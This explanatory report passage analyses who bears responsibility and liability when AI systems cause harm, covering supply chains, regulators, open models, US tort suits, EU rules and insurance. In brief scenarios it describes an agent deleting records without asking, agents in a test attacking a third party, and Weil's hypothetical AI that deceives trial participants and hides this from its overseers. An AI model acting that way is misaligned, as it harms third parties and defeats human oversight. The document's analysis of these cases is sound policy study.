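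A fault in one service can spread to many products. A business may notice it only when its own product behaves strangely, and may then struggle to find its source. Companies may also take responsibility only for the components they control, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes.

Hidden instructions make this worse. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how each organisation in a chain can add standing instructions to a model without seeing the others' instructions. In the payroll case, the developer might have told the model to avoid unnecessary questions, and the company might have told it to save storage space, without the employee seeing either instruction. Each is reasonable on its own, but together they could encourage the agent to delete without asking.

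The EU's Court of Justice has faced a similar problem in data-protection law. According to Cobbe and colleagues, it has held that several organisations can be responsible for the same chain of data processing, and that an organisation can be responsible even without access to the data. But an organisation is not normally responsible for stages it does not influence. Dividing responsibility by control in this way is sensible, provided an investigator can get the records that show who influenced each stage.

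### Does "shared responsibility" let developers off?

The World Economic Forum's *Charting a course for ethical AI governance* divides responsibility among "developers, users, regulators, and beyond". It expects users to deploy AI responsibly and understand its implications. Critics object that such language lets developers pass duties to people who cannot carry them out. The payroll employee, for instance, could not have understood the implications of a test result that the developer never disclosed.

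Contracts can also help developers avoid responsibility. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of "ownership without liability", in which software companies use their terms of service to deny responsibility for products they own. Cobbe and colleagues note that AI providers generally use standard contracts, at least for smaller customers. A small payroll company, for example, would have little power to negotiate better terms because it needs the provider far more than the provider needs it.

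The objection holds for duties that require information or authority the user does not have. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why users may not know about a risk, and each calls for a different response. If a supplier keeps a known danger confidential, the law can require disclosure. If the supplier doesn't know about it, the supplier may need to test more. If the danger appears only when a business connects the model to its own systems, that business has to test the combination.

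The objection does not show that users should have no duties. The payroll company could have kept deleted records for 30 days without knowing how the developer trained the model.

A duty on users can also help them obtain information, if a regulator supports it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to make sure that their outsourcing suppliers disclose important problems and give auditors access. Reed and colleagues report that suppliers responded by offering special contract terms for financial firms. But banks are valuable customers, and smaller businesses have less bargaining power. For them, placing the duty to disclose directly on the developer would be more reliable.

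### Where people put the human check

The instructions programmers write for coding agents, which write and edit software, show how people divide work between themselves and AI in practice. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 files of these instructions from 8,893 public software projects. About a fifth of the files contained instructions related to accountability.

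The researchers read 95 of those files closely. In 57, the agent had to get a person's approval before acting, but only 15 called for a person to review what it had produced. About four in ten included an instruction to leave certain decisions to a person, for example when a task was unclear. Such an instruction might have saved the restaurant's records, because the agent would have had to ask what "closed" meant.

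Approval is the right check for a permanent deletion because a review afterwards comes too late. But approval helps only if the person can see what they are approving. If the employee had clicked "yes" on a box that read "Delete 4,200 records?", the company could have blamed them for a decision they had no real chance to examine. For code, which a programmer can usually correct before release, reviewing the result may matter more. Gao and colleagues warn that quick approval can create a sense of control without catching mistakes.

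Most of the instructions were also written in ordinary language, and an agent may fail to follow them. Few were in settings or scripts that can block an action automatically. One project blocked a command that discards work, noting that such commands had "caused work loss multiple times". The researchers did not test whether agents obeyed their instructions, and private companies may use different checks.

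### What regulators answer for

Regulators can contribute to a disaster too. In April 2010, an explosion on an oil rig that BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused a huge spill. The federal agency that regulated drilling had granted so many exceptions and overlooked so many violations that Thompson thinks its officials may have been as responsible as many people at BP.

Corruption was part of the problem, but the agency also had the conflicting jobs of encouraging drilling and making it safe. The government later split the agency into three. CAISI has a milder version of this conflict because it also represents American interests abroad. The conflict would matter more if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and gave CAISI power over what companies may develop.

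Suppose a regulator approves a model in March, and in June the model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers. Whether the regulator shares the blame depends on what its officials knew and could have done:

- If the developer hid a failed test, the developer is mainly at fault, though officials may have to explain why they relied on its word.
- If officials saw the failed test and approved the model without a good reason, they share responsibility for the harm.
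- If careful testing would not have revealed the danger, the approval may have been reasonable. Officials must still act quickly once they learn of it.

Approval should not excuse the developer in any of these cases. The developer still knows more about the model and can usually correct it faster. If approval ended the developer's responsibility, the developer would have less reason to look for dangers afterwards.

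American law protects many policy decisions by officials from lawsuits, so regulators mostly account for their decisions through published reasons, legislative hearings and inquiries, such as the Federal Reserve's review of its failures in supervising Silicon Valley Bank. An inquiry needs to establish who made each decision, even if it doesn't publish their names. Thompson criticises the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks for phrases such as "Information was not shared", because reformers can't tell from them whose job needs to change.

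Regulators should also be held responsible when they fail to give guidance. Reed and colleagues found that the British data-protection regulator's main AI guidance covered only systems that predate generative AI, so businesses that use agents must guess what precautions the regulator expects. Some may avoid monitoring their agents closely, because good records make it easier to prove that they knew about a problem. A regulator could reduce that incentive by treating companies more leniently when they report faults promptly.

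### When anyone can download the model

Dividing responsibility is hardest when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, change and run. The developer has complete control before release, but afterwards it cannot monitor every use, force anyone to install a correction, or recall the copies.

If the payroll company had used a model on the developer's computers, the developer could have made the model ask before large deletions and protected every customer at once. With a downloaded model, the developer could only publish a corrected version and hope the company installed it. Responsibility for daily use therefore shifts towards the company. But the decision to release the model matters more, because the developer cannot reverse it.

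Someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards deserves most of the blame for what follows, but a developer can expect that somebody will try. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, told NTIA that testing a model only as its developer intends to deploy it is "insufficient". It wanted testers to be able to fine-tune the model too. Such testing seems especially important before an open release.

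The EU's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those that pose systemic risk, but the Commission's guidance on modified models leaves a gap. Someone who removed a model's safeguards with very little computing would not take on a provider's duties, because they would fall far below the threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original model.

A fair division would make the developer answer for dangers it could have found before release, including those that appear after cheap and predictable changes to the model. Anyone who modified the model would answer for the effects of the change, and a business that used it would answer for the permissions it gave it. Making the developer answer for every later use would go too far, because the developer may earn nothing from a downloaded copy, and because open release lets independent researchers look for faults that a company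 might hide in a closed model.

A regulator that wants to prevent severe harm from an open model has to act before release, because a later order to withdraw the model will not delete the copies people have already downloaded. Businesses that download the model have to do much of the work of guarding against less severe dangers. A payroll company, for example, would have to do its own testing and monitoring, even if nobody on its staff knew how.

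## Who pays when an AI system causes harm?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could change how the company tests its models, but people injured by an AI system usually have to bring their own claims for compensation. Most such claims in the United States rely on tort law, which covers wrongful injury and loss. The victim must prove more than moral responsibility.

### What a victim has to prove

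Suppose the hospital patient with chest pain, whom the chatbot offered an appointment in three weeks, has a heart attack after nine days and sues the model's developer. The patient could bring three main kinds of claim.

In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. The patient must identify a precaution that a careful company would have taken, such as a filter that directs anyone who mentions chest pain to the emergency line. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that victims can't just argue that the company should not have built or deployed the system, because current law doesn't count that as a reasonable precaution.

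A developer's published promises can help the patient's case. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common in the industry. If the developer skipped a precaution described in its own policy, the patient has good evidence that the precaution was practical.

In a product liability claim, the patient has to show that the chatbot had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, and that the defect caused the injury. The patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, although arguments about whether a safer design was available often resemble arguments about carelessness. But the patient must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, and American courts have often hesitated to treat software or information as one.

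Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of harm from a neighbour's pet tiger and from rubble thrown by dynamite blasting. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry large risks even when everyone takes care. Weil thinks courts could extend it to AI systems that nobody can reliably predict or control. A court might apply the rule to training a frontier model, which is uncommon, but not to answering patients' questions with a chatbot, which no longer is.

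| Type of claim | What the patient must prove | How the developer might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | It took the precautions a careful company would take |
| Product liability | The chatbot is a product with a defect, and the defect caused the injury | A chatbot is a service, or its design was reasonably safe |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity is abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the injury | Running a chatbot is an ordinary activity |

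The patient has to prove causation in all three. If prompt treatment would not have prevented the heart attack, the chatbot's bad advice did not cause it.

### How liability changes a safety decision

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a precaution that removes a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 million in harm to other people. The expected harm, meaning the average over many such cases, is 1 per cent of $500 million, or $5 million. The precaution is worth taking because it costs $3 million less than the expected harm it prevents.

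A developer that never has to pay for harm saves $2 million by skipping the precaution. If it has to pay in full, it saves $3 million on average by taking the precaution. Negligence law gives the developer the same incentive to take the precaution, provided victims can discover and prove what it failed to do.

Strict liability makes a difference when nobody yet knows how to remove a risk. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 million in harm, and no known precaution would help. A careful developer would owe nothing for that harm under negligence law, but under strict liability it would face an expected cost of $5 million, which gives it a reason to fund safety research or postpone the release.

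Either incentive can fail if the developer doesn't expect to pay the full cost:

| Situation | Cost of the precaution | Expected damages it avoids | Does the developer save money by taking it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $2 million | $0 | No |
| Full liability | $2 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Victims have only a 30 per cent chance of winning | $2 million | $1.5 million | No |
| The company can pay only $100 million | $2 million | $1 million | No |

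In the last case, a disaster would bankrupt the company, which could lose no more than the $100 million it has. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $200 million at stake.

The largest developers could pay for $500 million in harm. But the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales would cover less than an eighth of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The prospect of paying for harm therefore gives developers the weakest incentive to prevent the worst disasters.

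### Lawsuits over chatbots

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida issued an important early ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia had sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The judge let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution.

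The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and its distinction between design defects and the content of conversations may be hard to apply. If a chatbot encourages a distressed user, for example, the victim's family may call that a design defect, while the company may call it content.

In a similar case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for negligence and product liability, among other claims. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused the product, citing terms that prohibited bypassing its safeguards and required parental consent for users under 18. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

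In California, misuse is a complete defense to a product liability claim only if it was the sole cause of the harm and so unusual that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. A developer that trains its model to respond to suicidal users will struggle to argue that it did not foresee such conversations. It can still argue that its safeguards were reasonable, and a court can reduce the damages if the user was partly at fault.

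Washenko (2026) reported in June that another parent had filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and other plaintiffs, announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Some cases concern medical advice like the hospital chatbot's. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, Law360 reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. If courts accepted that argument,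 they could compare the chatbot with a doctor, whose duties to patients are much clearer than a software company's.

A claim against an AI developer is harder to win when a user harms someone else. A woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. If the court agrees, the case could end before the plaintiff obtains OpenAI's internal records. Those records might show whether the company's systems had detected any warning signs, which a regulator would also want to know.

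### Europe's new product liability rules

A revised European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product. EU consumers have been able to claim compensation for damage from defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, but the old rules did not clearly cover software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised directive into national law, and it will apply to products that go on the market after that date.

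Under the revised directive, a victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Once a claim looks plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's account is probably right. The company can rebut these presumptions.

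These rules would greatly help the hospital patient, because the developer and the software firm that built the chatbot hold most of the evidence. If both were liable, either could have to pay the full amount and could then try to recover a share from the other. Neither could use its terms of service to escape the patient's claim. A company that controls a product's updates is also responsible for defects those updates introduce, so a developer could not escape liability for them by showing that the version it originally sold was safe.

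The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The restaurant whose pay records an agent deleted could not claim either, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes data they use for work.

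A company can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. Developers may rely on this defence often, since their models fail in surprising ways. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt too.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped with some claims that the product rules leave out. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims would still have had to show fault under national law, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system might have benefited.

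In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of the AI liability rules and the case for a renewed approach. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that centrist parties disagree about reviving the rules. A Green member rejected the argument that liability holds back innovation, saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

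### The SAFE AI Act's liability rule

The revised European directive would not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company and because a developer can defend itself by showing that it had not put the product on the market. The draft US SAFE AI Act could close both gaps, since Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

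Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, so it was a third party, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone. To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show what OpenAI should have done differently, even though OpenAI holds most of the evidence. If the draft's rule applies whether or not the developer was careless, Hugging Face would only have to prove what the agents did and what damage they caused.

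The word "unintended" could cause disputes over whose intentions count. When a criminal tricks a model into attacking a hospital, the criminal intends the attack but the developer does not. If only the developer's intentions count, the developer may have to pay for many kinds of misuse. If the user's intentions count as well, the hospital may be able to sue only the criminal. In the payroll case, neither the developer nor the employee wanted the restaurant's records deleted, so the restaurant might be able to claim from the developer even though the payroll company gave the agent permission to delete files.

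The rule would also differ in purpose from the civil penalties in the sponsors' earlier outline, which would punish violations but not compensate victims. Another liability proposal in Congress, Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### Weil's proposal for near-misses

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that AI companies take too much risk because other people bear much of the potential harm. He would make developers strictly liable for harm their systems cause. Since no company could pay for the largest catastrophes, he would also have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a smaller accident reveals that a developer had created the risk of one.

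Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces others into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. The drug harms 100 people, causing each a loss of $100,000, or $10 million in total. A court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 people harmed would receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages.

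American law is a long way from allowing this. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. In Weil's example they would also be 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times or more will be constitutional. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. With a law, developers would also know about the risk of liability before the first case.

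The chance of a catastrophe would be hard to estimate. If the true figure in the example were 0.02 per cent, the punitive damages should be $200 million, not $2 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. That is a fair point, but a jury must choose a figure for the case in front of it, while a regulator can revise its estimate as evidence improves.

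The proposal also depends on near-misses occurring. If a developer expects a one-in-ten chance that a dangerous system will cause a smaller accident first, a $2 billion award adds just $200 million to its expected costs. Weil accepts that liability would work badly if near-misses were rare. He also warns that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely.

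### Innovation, causation and open models

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see tort law as a way of filling gaps until governments regulate AI, and worry that strict liability could hinder innovation. Weil answers that a developer made to pay for its risks would give up only projects whose risks exceed their benefits.

This answer is incomplete because developers don't receive all the benefits of their work. Suppose a medical model would produce $100 million in benefits and $30 million in expected harm, and its developer would earn $20 million of the benefits. Society would gain $70 million from its release, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $10 million and might not release it. Weil proposes paying for such benefits directly through subsidies or prizes, which could work if governments can identify the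 right projects. Ball instead proposes shielding certified developers from liability, which would leave some victims of misuse without compensation from the developer.

Claimants must still prove causation under strict liability. If a terrorist consulted a chatbot, two textbooks and an expert, a court would have to decide whether the chatbot made a difference. Some harms, such as the effect of disinformation on an election, may give nobody a claim for compensation.

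Liability is even harder to apply to downloadable models. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its open model to build a biological weapon, but not if rivals learned from the model, competition sped up, and another company then released something dangerous. He therefore accepts that governments may need to regulate open release directly. Victims may also be unable to show which model someone used, because a downloaded copy need not send any records to its developer.

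Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of the writers Weil was replying to, has since offered a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for AI liability. But in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) also calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects and argues that regulation before any harm occurs is urgently needed. Society relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own models, but fear of creating evidence for a negligence claim may discourage them from looking.

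Strict liability would reduce this problem because the developer would owe compensation whether or not it knew about the danger. A supervisor or auditor who could investigate without the developer's permission would reduce it further.

### What insurers can add

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models' abilities are. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to provide coverage or investors to set aside enough money. This would give someone more cautious than the developer a say before any harm occurred.

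In the earlier example, an insurer covering the whole $500 million would charge at least $5 million. If the developer took the $2 million precaution, the insurer could remove that charge, and the developer would save $3 million straight away. But an insurer that covered only $100 million would expect to lose $1 million, and would have little reason to insist on a precaution that cost twice as much. Legislators would therefore have to set the required cover high enough to give insurers a reason to insist on precautions.

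Insurers could also demand audits or monitor a system themselves. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that wants to monitor all the AI agents a company runs, block harmful actions, and insure the remaining risk. Harbor has raised $10 million, which would cover only small losses unless larger insurers shared the risk.

Many established insurers are moving in the other direction. Older business policies often neither included nor excluded AI, which the industry calls "silent AI". In July, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. In August, Rosanes (2026) counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in the United States in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Insurers operating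 under ordinary state approval offered no replacement cover.

Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, and most businesses had not checked whether they were still covered. These policies mainly protect businesses that use AI, not the frontier developers. If a payroll company's AI agent deleted a customer's records, the company might only then discover that it had to pay for the loss itself. If it could not afford to, the customer would go uncompensated.

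Excluding harm caused by AI from an insurance policy may make a business more careful about which AI system it buys, but it also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the system.

Governments could encourage insurers to return by limiting how much a developer might owe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did this for American nuclear power by requiring operators to buy insurance and capping their liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the Act as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe. A cap could make payment for smaller accidents more reliable. But a developer with a $100 million cap would have the same reason to skip the $2 million precaution as a company with only $100 million, so a regulator would have to require the precaution.
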